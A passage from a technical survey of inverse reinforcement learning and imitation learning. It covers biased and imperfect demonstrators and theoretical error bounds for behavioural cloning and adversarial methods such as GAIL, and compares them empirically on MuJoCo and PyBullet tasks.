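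Several researchers have built particular biases into IRL's model of the expert. Evans and colleagues used an approximation of hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly over the first few steps of delay and more slowly after that. Singh and colleagues allowed for experts who are sensitive to risk.

Another option is to learn the biases from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 by fitting a flexible planner to observed behaviour. They made the problem solvable by assuming either that the planner starts close to a noisily rational one or that the program can first train on behaviour with a known reward. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues learned the planner and the reward in separate steps and ran into considerable practical difficulties. The method doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because it uses these assumptions, rather than a preference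 for simple explanations, to separate the biases from the reward.

Chan and colleagues tested IRL in 2021 with many models of behaviour from psychology. According to Skalse and Abate, wrong models could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced them. Improving a model can therefore be worthwhile even though the worst-case theorems offer no guarantee for a model that is nearly right.

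### Several imperfect experts

It may be easier to say how good a demonstrator is than what kind of mistakes they make. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires only a limit on how much less return each demonstrator gets than the best policy. The method keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. For example, if a demonstrator always turns left and has a limit of 0.1, the method discards any reward under which turning right would earn over 0.1 more return than turning left.

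Additional demonstrators can only shrink the set of remaining rewards, and the true reward stays in the set as long as no limit is set too low. A new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if the limit is below the share of the demonstrator's visits that go to new state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already covered. With 50 pairs covered and a fifth of visits going to new ones, this threshold is 0.004, on a scale where no policy can earn more than 1. The set often shrinks under weaker conditions too.

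Kim and colleagues also bound how badly the truly optimal policy could score under any reward that remains. They average the demonstrators' occupancy measures and limits, using the weights that make the bound smallest. The optimal policy's loss is at most the distance between its occupancy measure and the averaged one, plus the average limit. Several imperfect demonstrators with different weaknesses can therefore be nearly as informative as one excellent one. A separate theorem applies even if the demonstrators are not close to the best policy on average, as long as each badly wrong reward is excluded by at least one demonstrator's limit.

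Maximum entropy methods lack this guarantee because they tend to assign a high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often. Kim and colleagues constructed cases where the bound on their method's error is as small as we like, while a maximum entropy method and a method based on ranking the demonstrators both still have a fixed error. Their method also did better than the alternatives they tested in grid worlds and in fine-tuning a language model.

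Someone still has to supply the limits, which requires the kind of assumption about people that Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind. If the limits are too loose, the method excludes almost no rewards. The remaining set also always contains a constant reward, so Kim and colleagues need additional rules to choose a useful one.

### Experts who are still learning

A person trying out films from different genres may watch a dozen comedies before discovering that they like thrillers. An ordinary IRL method would treat those comedies as evidence of what the person likes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning what they like.

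The first assumption is only that the viewer's average loss per film, compared with always choosing the best genre, shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then do almost as well as the viewer by predicting that the most recent choice is the best one. But whatever method the observer uses to infer the whole reward, there is some viewer of this kind for whom the average error in the inferred reward never disappears. For example, someone who has settled on thrillers may never reveal whether they prefer comedy to horror.

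The observer can infer more from a viewer who keeps making Boltzmann errors while their estimates of the genres converge to the truth. Suppose there are five genres, and the viewer eventually chooses thrillers 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 2.5 per cent. With β = 1, thrillers are worth ln 36, or 3.6, more than any other genre. If the first 50 films are spread evenly over the genres and the rest follow the settled pattern, the difference calculated from the overall frequencies is only 1.6 after 100 films, but 3.2 after 1,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that inferring the reward from overall frequencies works in the long run for such a viewer, provided the observer knows β and the sum of the rewards.

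### Information missing from the record

An expert can also look irrational because the dataset leaves something out. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the dataset omits blood pressure, a standard IRL method will infer that B is better and that the doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

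In this case, copying the doctors goes wrong even in the same hospital. Suppose nothing else in the record is related to blood pressure. A GAIL learner that gave A to a random quarter of patients would match the record perfectly, and the best possible discriminator would output 0.5 for every patient. But the learner would give 37.5 per cent of patients the wrong treatment, compared with 25 per cent if it gave everyone B.

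Benac and colleagues estimate how much information must be missing if the doctors were acting almost optimally, without trying to recover the missing blood pressures themselves. Their method first fits an ordinary maximum causal entropy reward to the record and freezes it. For each patient, it then finds the smallest adjustments to the reward that make the doctor's actions look nearly optimal. The total size of the adjustments indicates how much information the record may lack. In their experiments, this total rose in proportion to the amount of missing information, and leaving out unimportant features changed it little.

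The record would look the same if the data were complete and the doctors were careless. Benac and colleagues acknowledge this and choose to trust the doctors. If that trust is misplaced, their method will attribute the doctors' mistakes to information that never existed.

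## How errors grow with task length in cloning and in adversarial imitation

A learner with few demonstrations will make mistakes even with the right model of the expert and a complete record, and in a long task one mistake can lead to others. Behavioural cloning gives the learner no practice at recovering from mistakes, whereas an adversarial learner makes them in its own runs and can learn to correct them. This is the usual explanation for why adversarial methods should need fewer demonstrations. Theory supports this explanation in some settings, but in others cloning does just as well.

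### One slip in a thousand steps

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss from cloning can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a cloned policy departs from the expert's action with probability ε in the states the expert visits, the task lasts T steps, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The policy's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most εT². Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, add that in some problems the loss does grow with the square of T.

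Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short informal derivation. The first slip comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), because the learner must get the previous t − 1 steps right. If it is lost from then on, it loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps. The expected loss is therefore

Σₜ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) · (T − t + 1), summed over t from 1 to T.

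For ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, this is about 368 steps. If the learner loses only one step per slip and then continues as before, the expected loss is εT, or 1 step.

| Steps in the task | Loss if one slip ruins the rest | Loss if each slip costs one step | Bound εT² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 | 1,000 |

If one mistake ruins every step after it, doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the loss. The growth slows in longer tasks because a run cannot lose more steps than it contains.

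A mistake affects only one step if recovery is possible and the learner knows how to recover. Ross and colleagues measure the first condition by u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the learner follows the expert afterwards. If the learner's error rate is ε in the states the learner itself visits, its total loss exceeds the expert's by at most uεT. But cloning limits the error rate only in the states the expert visits. An expert runner might regain its balance within a few steps of a stumble, but a cloned runner may not know how, because it has never seen a stumble.

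DAgger fills this gap by letting the learner act and asking the expert what it would have done in each state the learner reached. The expert must therefore be available throughout training, whereas adversarial imitation needs only the original recordings and an environment where the learner can practise.

### Matching visits as well as actions

A policy's expected return depends only on its occupancy measure and the reward, so a learner whose visits are close to the expert's has a similar return. The discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), known as the *effective horizon*, so misplacing a given share of them lowers the return by an amount proportional to the effective horizon. With cloning, the loss contains this factor twice, because wrong actions accumulate into a shift in the states visited, and the learner can then lose reward at every step it spends in the wrong states.

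Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, derived bounds for both methods, assuming finitely many states and actions and rewards no larger than R_max in size. For cloning, let ε be the KL divergence between the expert's and the learner's action probabilities, averaged over the expert's states. The loss is then at most

2√2 · R_max · √ε / (1 − γ)².

For GAIL, the loss is at most a constant times √ε / (1 − γ), where ε is the divergence between the expert's and the learner's occupancy measures. With γ = 0.99, the horizon factor is 1 / (1 − γ)² = 10,000 for cloning and 1 / (1 − γ) = 100 for GAIL.

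Xu and colleagues caution that this does not make GAIL better overall. The two bounds use different kinds of error, and a simple problem called Cliff shows how much this matters. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a task in which one wrong action sends the learner over an edge, where it stays for the rest of the episode. A learner that takes that action with probability 0.001 at the first of 1,000 steps, and never afterwards, loses 1 step on average. Its error rate over the expert's steps is one in a million, and 0.000001 × 1,000² = 1. Its occupancy measure misplaces 0.001 of its visits, and 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.

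Both calculations give the same loss because the policy is the same. The mismatch in visits is the larger number because it already includes the consequences of the slip. Adversarial imitation does better than cloning only if practice reduces this mismatch below what cloning achieves from the same demonstrations.

Swamy and colleagues sort imitation methods by what the learner tries to match. In their bounds, ε is how far the learner falls short of the best possible result in its game against the discriminator.

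| What the learner matches | What it needs besides demonstrations | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's total for every candidate reward, over its own runs | Practice | εT |
| The long-run value of the expert's actions, in recorded states | Nothing | εT² |
| The long-run value of the expert's actions, in its own states | Practice and an expert to consult | uεT |

GAIL belongs in or near the first row, and DAgger in the last. For the first two rows, Swamy and colleagues found problems where the loss grows as fast as the bound allows. Their results also hold for continuous states, but rest on the assumptions that the discriminator can represent the true reward and that training gets within ε of the best result. With few demonstrations, ε may be large because the learner has only a rough estimate of the expert's averages.

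Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, tried to match the expert's state-action visits without having the learner act in the environment. Their method, ValueDICE, rewrites the KL divergence between the learner's and expert's occupancy measures so that training needs only the expert's recorded transitions and a sample of starting states. Swamy and colleagues propose a similar method, which belongs to the second row and so has an error bound quadratic in task length.

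### How many demonstrations are enough

Rajaraman and colleagues studied how the loss depends on the number of demonstrations, n, in a task with S states and T steps, where the same state may require different actions at different steps. If the expert is deterministic, cloning loses at most about ST²/n. In the worst case, no method does better, even if it can consult the expert during n practice episodes. In states missing from its data, the learner doesn't know what the expert would do or where each action leads.

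Knowing the dynamics removes the second kind of ignorance. MIMIC-MD, a method by Rajaraman and colleagues, copies the expert in recorded states and, in the others, chooses actions that bring its overall visits closer to the expert's. Its loss is at most about the smaller of T√(S/n) and ST^(3/2)/n. The table gives these bounds for 10 states and 100 steps, ignoring constants. No policy can lose more than 100 in this case.

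| Demonstrations | Cloning | MIMIC-MD with known dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 (no guarantee) | 32 |
| 1,000 | 100 (no guarantee) | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 |

The bound for cloning is informative only when n exceeds ST, here 1,000, while the bound for MIMIC-MD is informative once n exceeds S, here 10. This is the clearest theoretical support for the idea that knowing the environment can make up for missing demonstrations. GAIL can gain such knowledge by practising, as it did for 25 million steps on the half-cheetah, but the theorem covers MIMIC-MD, not GAIL. Rajaraman and colleagues stress that matching the expert's visits without copying its recorded actions exactly is a different method from MIMIC-MD.

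Xu and colleagues' results for finite data also suggest that GAIL's advantage is greatest when demonstrations are scarce. With m expert pairs, their bound for cloning a deterministic expert shrinks as 1/m, while GAIL's shrinks only as 1/√m. Ignoring constants, GAIL's bound is still lower until m reaches 1/(1 − γ)², or 10,000 pairs when γ = 0.99, because it grows more slowly with the horizon. This calculation assumes independent pairs, but pairs from the same run depend on each other. In their MuJoCo tests with three demonstrations, cloning similarly fell behind GAIL as γ increased.

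A simple discriminator is less likely to overfit, but one that always gives the same output cannot distinguish a good policy from a bad one. The bound for GAIL therefore includes a factor that grows as the true reward becomes harder to build from the discriminator's functions.

### Cloning without the quadratic penalty

Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning solves Ross and Bagnell's example of quadratic growth perfectly after a single demonstration. The example shows how much a policy with error rate ε can lose, but a policy cloned from that demonstration would not have that error rate.

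*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies cloning with *log loss*, the usual training method, which makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. It measures errors over whole runs instead of single steps. Let p be the probability that the learner and a deterministic expert disagree at least once during a run. A run without any disagreement earns the expert's return, so the learner's expected return is at most Rp below the expert's, where R is the largest possible total reward.

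Until their first disagreement, the learner and the expert pass through the same states. The probability p is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, so we can measure it on the expert's runs and needn't worry about where the learner's mistakes lead. Log loss keeps p small because a policy that gives even one recorded action a low probability also gives the whole run a low probability. Foster and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

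8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. For a million candidates and 95 per cent confidence, this is about 140R/n. With 1,400 demonstrations, the learner loses at most a tenth of the largest possible total, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000. With four demonstrations, the bound guarantees nothing.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's εT² bound. A policy that slips once in 1,000 steps on average makes at least one slip in 63 per cent of 1,000-step runs. If training reduces that share, p, to 0.1 per cent, the error rate per step, ε, is about one in a million and εT² is about 1. For a given number of demonstrations, the bound on p stays the same as tasks get longer, so the bound on ε shrinks. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the loss grows in proportion to T.

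The result holds only if the expert's policy is among the candidates and |Π| does not grow with the length of the task. A neural network that uses the same weights at every step meets the second condition, but a policy with a separate table for each step does not, because ln |Π| is then proportional to T. This makes the dependence on T quadratic again, which explains Rajaraman and colleagues' less favourable result.

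Practice cannot always improve on this. Foster and colleagues constructed a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method loses at least a constant times T/n, even if it knows the dynamics and can consult the expert. But they note that practice may help in cases their theory doesn't cover, such as when no candidate policy matches the expert exactly.

Randomness in the expert's choices makes cloning harder. The bound then shrinks only as 1/√n in general. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, keeping the loss below a fixed level can take a number of demonstrations proportional to T². The maximum causal entropy model behind AIRL assumes that the expert's choices are random in this way.

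### When actions are continuous

In Foster and colleagues' argument, a run succeeds only if the learner takes exactly the expert's actions. A robot's torques vary continuously, so a learner that outputs 0.5001 instead of 0.5 has made an error, and p is 1 even for an excellent imitator. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a learner can predict smooth actions to within about 1/n on average and still never match them exactly.

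They then showed that these small errors can grow exponentially. Their examples are deterministic systems that seem easy to control, because any disturbance dies away exponentially fast, with or without the expert in charge. For every learning method that returns a smooth policy, with no randomness or the same random noise in every state, some of these systems make the loss at least a constant times

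1.05^T × (the best achievable error in the expert's states),

up to a ceiling set by how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system is real. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would not imitate either expert. A smooth policy that imitates well must therefore destabilise one of the systems, where its small errors multiply.

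This limit applies to any method that learns from recordings alone, including IRL without practice, even if the learner knows the true reward. A learner that knew the dynamics could avoid the limit by considering only policies that keep the system stable, so such knowledge helps much more here than in Foster and colleagues' worst case. But the theorem does not show that GAIL would learn a stable policy by practising.

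Learners that train only from recordings can sometimes avoid exponential error growth too. They can commit to several actions at a time (*action chunking*), or use a diffusion model as the policy, which can be more random in some states than in others. In a simulation of one of the hard systems, ordinary cloning accumulated large errors, a diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions helped further. Yet applying no control eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies. Cloning can also avoid exponential growth if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. If the system itself may be unstable, however, no method that relies only on recordings avoids it in the worst case.

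Cloning errors may grow more slowly on real tasks. When Foster and colleagues cloned an expert on the MuJoCo walker, the share of reward lost did not increase with the length of the task, even though the walker's actions are continuous.

### How quickly IRL can learn a reward

Most of these bounds concern only the policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) also bounds the error in the reward. The analysis assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that, for any weights, the learner can compute the best policy, meaning the one that maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus scaled by β. The learner chooses the reward under which the demonstrations fall least short of that best policy. Maximum causal entropy IRL and GAIL both start from this optimization problem.

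The policy error here is the KL divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's. If some choice of weights reproduces the expert's policy and the dynamics are deterministic, both this divergence and the squared error in the weights shrink roughly as d/n. Earlier bounds for IRL policies shrank only as 1/√n. Going from 100 to 10,000 demonstrations divides the new bound by 100 and the earlier ones by 10. The expert needn't visit every state, but the theorem applies only once n is large enough. In deterministic environments, no method can learn the weights at a faster rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

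Cloning achieves the same d/n rate when d features describe the expert's policy. The choice between the two methods then depends on whether the reward or the policy is simpler to describe.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour scale each direction of reward error by how strongly it affects behaviour. If behaviour is 10,000 times less sensitive to one combination of reward weights than to another, as measured by the curvature of the training objective, the bound allows an error 100 times as large in the first. Measured this way, the squared reward error equals the policy error up to constant factors, so a small error mainly means that the learned reward produces the right behaviour in the training environment.

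They also assume that every change in the weights changes the expert's behaviour, which rules out reward shaping that leaves behaviour unchanged. Without this assumption, their analysis covers only the part of the reward that behaviour reveals. If no weights reproduce the expert exactly, the method converges to the best fit, which may differ from the expert's reward. The theorem doesn't cover GAIL as people usually run it, with a neural network as the discriminator and no entropy bonus.

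### A perfect return from the wrong reward

A bound on the imitator's return does not limit how far the learned reward can be from the true one. Cloning meets its bounds without learning a reward. In the two-button example, the habit and deposit rewards both lead to zero loss in return for a task of any length, and returns measured with the original wiring cannot show which of the two is closer to the true reward.

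A small STARC distance between the learned and true rewards limits the loss in return. To infer a small distance from a small loss, we would have to know the loss from every change of policy that doesn't lower the learned return, but the bounds for cloning and GAIL cover only the policy that the learner ends up with. More demonstrations can bring that policy's loss down to zero while the learned reward stays just as far from the true one.

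## Comparisons with behavioural cloning on MuJoCo tasks

In theory, either cloning or adversarial imitation can perform better, so the case for adversarial methods rests largely on experiments. The best-known are in Ho and Ermon's paper introducing GAIL. With only four demonstrations, GAIL matched the expert on tasks where cloning did no better than random actions. Later researchers traced part of this lead to how Ho and Ermon subsampled the demonstrations, and found that a cloned policy can nearly match the expert after training on one complete demonstration.

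### The original GAIL experiment

Ho and Ermon used nine tasks, three small classics such as balancing a pole on a cart and six in MuJoCo. For each task they trained an expert with TRPO on the true reward, then gave the learners a few of its runs as demonstrations, with about 50 state-action pairs from each. Cloning and GAIL both trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Cloning learned from 70 per cent of the pairs and used the other 30 per cent to decide when to stop training, so with four demonstrations it learned from only about 140 pairs.

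The table gives the average returns for the smallest dataset on each MuJoCo task.

| Task | Demonstrations | Random actions | Cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 14 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −282 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Walker | 4 | 1 | 32 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 | −70 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
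| Reacher | 4 | −43 | −11 | −67 | −4 |

Reacher, in which an arm has to move its fingertip to a target, is the exception. With four demonstrations, GAIL did worse than random actions, while cloning came close to the expert. An entropy bonus of 0.001 raised GAIL's score to −32, still well below cloning's. The target moves from episode to episode, so the four demonstrations show only four targets. The discriminator may have memorised them, as Żołna and colleagues' discriminator memorised the starting positions of blocks. With 11 demonstrations, both methods scored about −6.

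On the other tasks, cloning improved as Ho and Ermon added demonstrations.

| Task | Cloning, 4 | Cloning, 11 | Cloning, 18 | Cloning, 25 | GAIL, 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 51 | 1,026 | 1,949 | 3,384 | 3,561 |
| HalfCheetah | −494 | 638 | 2,705 | 3,719 | 4,840 |
| Ant | 1,612 | 3,066 | 2,597 | 3,236 | 4,133 |
| Walker | 32 | 5,947 | 1,264 | 1,599 | 6,832 |

The gap between behavioural cloning and GAIL had almost closed on Hopper by 25 demonstrations, and it had shrunk a good deal on HalfCheetah and Ant. On Humanoid, cloning scored 5,661 with 240 demonstrations, compared with 10,362 for GAIL.

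Oddly, cloning did far better on Walker with 11 demonstrations than with 25, probably by chance. For each score on these larger tasks, Ho and Ermon trained one policy and ran it 50 times. The 50 runs show how much that policy's return varies, but not how a second trained policy would have scored. Ho and Ermon trained seven policies per setting only on Reacher and the three small tasks. The differences on Hopper and HalfCheetah with four demonstrations are too large to attribute to chance, but an individual score could easily be off by a lot.

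Practice alone doesn't explain GAIL's results. Ho and Ermon also ran a version of Abbeel and Ng's feature matching and gave it as much practice as GAIL. On Hopper it scored 3,572 from four demonstrations, as good as the expert. On Ant it scored −2,053, far below random actions. A simple feature-based reward was enough for Hopper, but Ant seems to have needed the more flexible reward that a discriminator provides.

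GAIL used 25 million steps of practice in the simulator to reach its scores on most tasks, while behavioural cloning used none. A real robot making 20 decisions a second would have to run continuously for about two weeks to take that many steps.

### Why missing steps hurt cloning more

A full run on most of these tasks lasts up to 1,000 steps, but the learners received about 50 state-action pairs from each. Kostrikov and colleagues copied this set-up in 2018 for their method, discriminator-actor-critic (DAC). They kept every 20th step of each demonstration, starting from a random point, and write that they did this to make the task harder. They add that cloning is competitive with GAIL when full trajectories are used.

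Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain this in *Rethinking ValueDice* by pointing out that MuJoCo's dynamics are almost deterministic and its episodes start from nearly the same state each time. If a learner has a complete recording and starts where the expert started, it knows the expert's first action. That action takes it to the second recorded state, where it again knows what to do. It can follow the recording to the end without meeting an unfamiliar state.

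If the recording keeps only every 20th step, the learner has to get through 19 unrecorded states before it reaches the next recorded one. A neural network does much better than guessing in these states, because neighbouring states resemble each other and call for similar actions, but its small errors can carry it away from the recording before the next recorded state.

Subsampling harms an adversarial learner much less. The discriminator compares how often the expert and the learner visit different state-action pairs, so the pairs don't have to be consecutive. Taking every 20th pair still gives a fair sample of the expert's visits. Since consecutive pairs are so similar, 50 pairs spread over a run contain much of the information in all 1,000. The learner finds out what happens between them by acting in the environment.

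This is consistent with theory. In a deterministic environment, the bound on the loss from cloning complete runs grows linearly with task length, rather than quadratically as in Rajaraman and colleagues' general result. For their example of 10 states, 100 steps and 100 demonstrations, the bound falls from 1,000, which guarantees nothing, to 10. The deterministic bound depends on the number of states only because episodes can start in different states.

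Subsampling also leaves the learner with less data, which would hurt cloning anyway. We can separate the two effects by comparing datasets with about the same number of pairs. Ho and Ermon's sets of 18 and 25 demonstrations contained 900 and 1,250 pairs, roughly as many as one complete run. With these sets, cloning scored 1,949 and 3,384 on Hopper, and 1,264 and 1,599 on Walker. Li and colleagues' cloned policies, trained on one complete run, nearly matched the expert. The missing steps therefore seem to hurt cloning beyond the effect of having less data, although the two groups also trained their networks differently.

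Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, see little practical justification for subsampling demonstrations, because someone who records a real robot normally has every step. They still subsampled in their own tests. GAIL's advantage with four subsampled demonstrations may be real but provide little evidence of an advantage with four complete ones.

### One complete demonstration

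Li and colleagues' finding about cloning came out of a puzzle over ValueDICE, which tries to match the expert's visits without practice. Kostrikov and colleagues introduced ValueDICE in 2019 and tested it with complete demonstrations. With one demonstration, it did as well as DAC or better on every task except Walker2d, where it scored slightly lower. Cloning usually failed to reach the expert's return with one demonstration, but with ten it reached it too. ValueDICE beat cloning from one demonstration even when neither method could practise.

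That last result was surprising because, when learning from recordings alone, no method can do much better than cloning in the worst case. Another method can still do better on particular tasks, but Li and colleagues suspected that ValueDICE outperformed cloning for reasons unrelated to matching the expert's visits, and they tested this in several ways.

Researchers set ValueDICE's discount factor to zero, which removed the effect of everything after the current step. They proved that, for a problem with finitely many states, copying the recorded actions is then an optimal solution. In their MuJoCo tests, this version could still beat ordinary behavioural cloning, so its advantage can't have come from accounting for where actions lead.

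Li and colleagues also found that cloning's return was good early in training and then declined, a sign that the network was overfitting the single demonstration. ValueDICE included a penalty that limits overfitting, and it did poorly when they removed the penalty. When they added *weight decay*, a standard penalty on large network weights, to cloning, cloning performed about as well as ValueDICE and nearly matched the expert.

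Overfitting may not be the full explanation. Kostrikov and colleagues report that they had already given cloning the same penalty as ValueDICE's policy. But their cloned policy also learned how much randomness to add to its actions, whereas Li and colleagues' predicted a single action. Li and colleagues found that using the same hidden layers to learn both the action and the randomness badly hurt cloning, so this implementation detail can decide which method appears better.

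The ranking changed again with subsampled demonstrations. Li and colleagues gave ValueDICE and DAC ten demonstrations that kept only every 20th step, and let both practise. DAC still worked, but ValueDICE failed. They conclude that ValueDICE had succeeded on complete demonstrations because it behaved much like cloning. They attribute its failure on subsampled ones to unstable training, since it lacks the slowly updated copy of the value network that DAC uses for stability.

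Li and colleagues also recommend testing on environments with more randomness and more varied starting states, because a task with deterministic dynamics and a narrow range of starting states is not hard to learn from one complete demonstration.

### Learning with less practice

Adversarial imitation needs much less interaction with the environment than it did when GAIL was published in 2016. DAC reduces this need by storing the learner's old runs, which GAIL discards after each update, and continuing to train both the policy and the discriminator on them. As a result, the discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of all the learner's past policies rather than with the current one. Kostrikov and colleagues did not correct for this, because the importance weights required are hard to estimate, but they found that DAC still worked well.

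With four subsampled demonstrations, DAC reached returns comparable to GAIL's in about a tenth of the environment steps on average. It was ahead on every task within the first million steps. Replacing GAIL's TRPO optimiser with PPO had helped less, cutting training from 25 million steps to about 10 million in one comparison.

A more recent approach also learns a model of the environment's dynamics. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) compares such a method with OPT-AIL, an adversarial method that doesn't learn a dynamics model. Both learned from 64 demonstrations. The table shows roughly how many practice steps each needed to reach its best performance.

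| Task | Without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 210,000 | 60,000 |
| Walker2d | 320,000 | 120,000 |
| Humanoid | 220,000 | 90,000 |

The model-based method matched the best competing method on Hopper and Walker2d and clearly beat all of them, including cloning and GAIL, on Humanoid. These results are averages over three training runs. At 20 decisions a second, 60,000 steps take 50 minutes, so training on a real robot looks more plausible. But 64 demonstrations are a lot for a human operator to provide, and the robot will still fall many times as it learns.

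### A study of half a million agents

Published adversarial methods differ in dozens of details, so it is hard to know why one scores higher than another. Orsini and colleagues at Google built a single program that could reproduce most of these methods and varied more than 50 settings at random. They trained over 120,000 agents in a first round, dropped the options that clearly did badly, and trained over 250,000 more for their main results. Each agent learned from 11 demonstrations, with only every 20th step kept.

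They tested each policy ten times during training and averaged its true return, so an agent that learns quickly scores higher than one that reaches the same return slowly. To compare two options, such as two reward formulas, they used the 95th percentile of the scores of all agents trained with each. Someone who tried 13 random combinations of the other settings would have about an even chance of matching or beating that score.

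The comparison between reward formulas depended on how the program handled the end of an episode. Five of the ten tasks can end early, when the robot falls or the simulated hand drops a pen. Without an absorbing state, −ln(1 − D) was far ahead on these five tasks and ln D was often the worst, as one would expect if survival bias explained much of the difference. Adding an absorbing state removed that lead, and −ln(1 − D) fell behind AIRL's formula on Humanoid and the pen task.

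Regularising the discriminator mattered less than many researchers had assumed. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, the learners did very well without it, and no method improved much on that. It helped on Humanoid and on the tasks with a simulated hand. Spectral normalisation was the best method overall. Dropout and weight decay, which adversarial methods had rarely used, did about as well as the gradient penalty designed for adversarial training. Without any of these, the discriminator worked best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Orsini and colleagues suspect that such slow learning itself regularises the discriminator.

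Orsini and colleagues found that one of the largest effects came from rescaling each number in the state to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before feeding it to the networks. Papers seldom discuss this step, but it could help or harm performance a lot, depending on the task, and often mattered more than the reward formula or the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm. When two papers report different scores for the same method, a difference in rescaling may be the cause.

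### When the expert is a person

For two of the tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, Orsini and colleagues had demonstrations from both people and a trained program, so they could change the expert while keeping the task fixed. Several of their recommendations depended on the expert. With human demonstrations, the learners did better with a smaller discriminator, a lower learning rate and more regularisation. The discriminator also worked better when it received only the states as input, whereas on most tasks with a program as the expert, including the actions helped.

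Differences between human demonstrations and a program's explain some of this. A person may pause to think before acting, which makes doing nothing by far the most common action recorded in that state, and a cloned policy that always took the most probable action might never move. People also choose differently in the same situation, and their choices may depend on earlier events that the current state doesn't record. The learner's episodes had a fixed length and the people's did not, so the learner may also have had to make the same movements at a different speed, which would make the expert's exact actions a poor guide.

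Orsini and colleagues conclude that demonstrations from trained programs are not a good substitute for human ones, and that methods developed only on program demonstrations may perform poorly when learning from people. They had human demonstrations for only two tasks, so we can't tell which of the individual differences would hold on other tasks. But nearly all the scores in this literature come from learning from program demonstrations.

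In the tasks with human demonstrations, the score also doesn't quite measure what the demonstrators were trying to achieve. The door task gives the highest reward when the door is fully open, but a person might consider the job done slightly earlier. Some of the hammering demonstrations earned a low return, and Orsini and colleagues suspect that these were failures. They still regard the task's reward as a reasonable way to judge a policy, but a learner could raise its score by departing from the demonstrators' intentions.

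### Giving every method the same tuning

Orsini and colleagues concentrated on adversarial methods. Arulkumaran and Lillrank compared them with cloning and with three methods that use practice but have no discriminator. These three derive a reward directly from the data:

- GMMIL rewards a state-action pair for resembling the expert's pairs and can penalise it for resembling the learner's own.
- RED trains one network to predict the output of another, fixed network on the expert's pairs, and rewards pairs where the prediction is accurate.
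- DRIL trains several cloned policies and rewards the learner where they agree.

Tuning used 20 trials per method. The tasks ran in PyBullet, a different physics simulator, so the scores are not comparable with those from MuJoCo. The table gives the average return over five training runs.

| | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 571 | 787 | 1,078 | 1,107 |
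| PPO trained on the true reward | 936 | 1,299 | 1,114 | 536 |
| Cloning | 629 | 509 | 1,006 | 220 |
| GMMIL | 591 | 226 | 1,193 | 645 |
| GAIL | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
| AIRL | 270 | 24 | 445 | 322 |
| FAIRL | 499 | −1,411 | 497 | 519 |
| RED | 403 | −1,374 | 641 | 548 |
| DRIL | 414 | −1,416 | 762 | 591 |

Cloning did best on two tasks and second best on Hopper, but came last on Walker2D. GMMIL was the most consistent. None of the adversarial methods did best on any task. Cloning was also by far the fastest to train, taking 18 seconds on Hopper, compared with about 44 minutes for a million steps of GAIL. GMMIL needed over 14 gigabytes of memory, about 25 times as much as GAIL. Arulkumaran and Lillrank recommend first trying methods that don't use a discriminator.

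This advice is useful when data is plentiful, but it may not hold for a handful of demonstrations. Each dataset held a million steps, or about 50,000 after subsampling. Even the smaller figure is 250 times the size of Ho and Ermon's smallest half-cheetah dataset. The data also came from a program that was still learning, not from a skilled expert.

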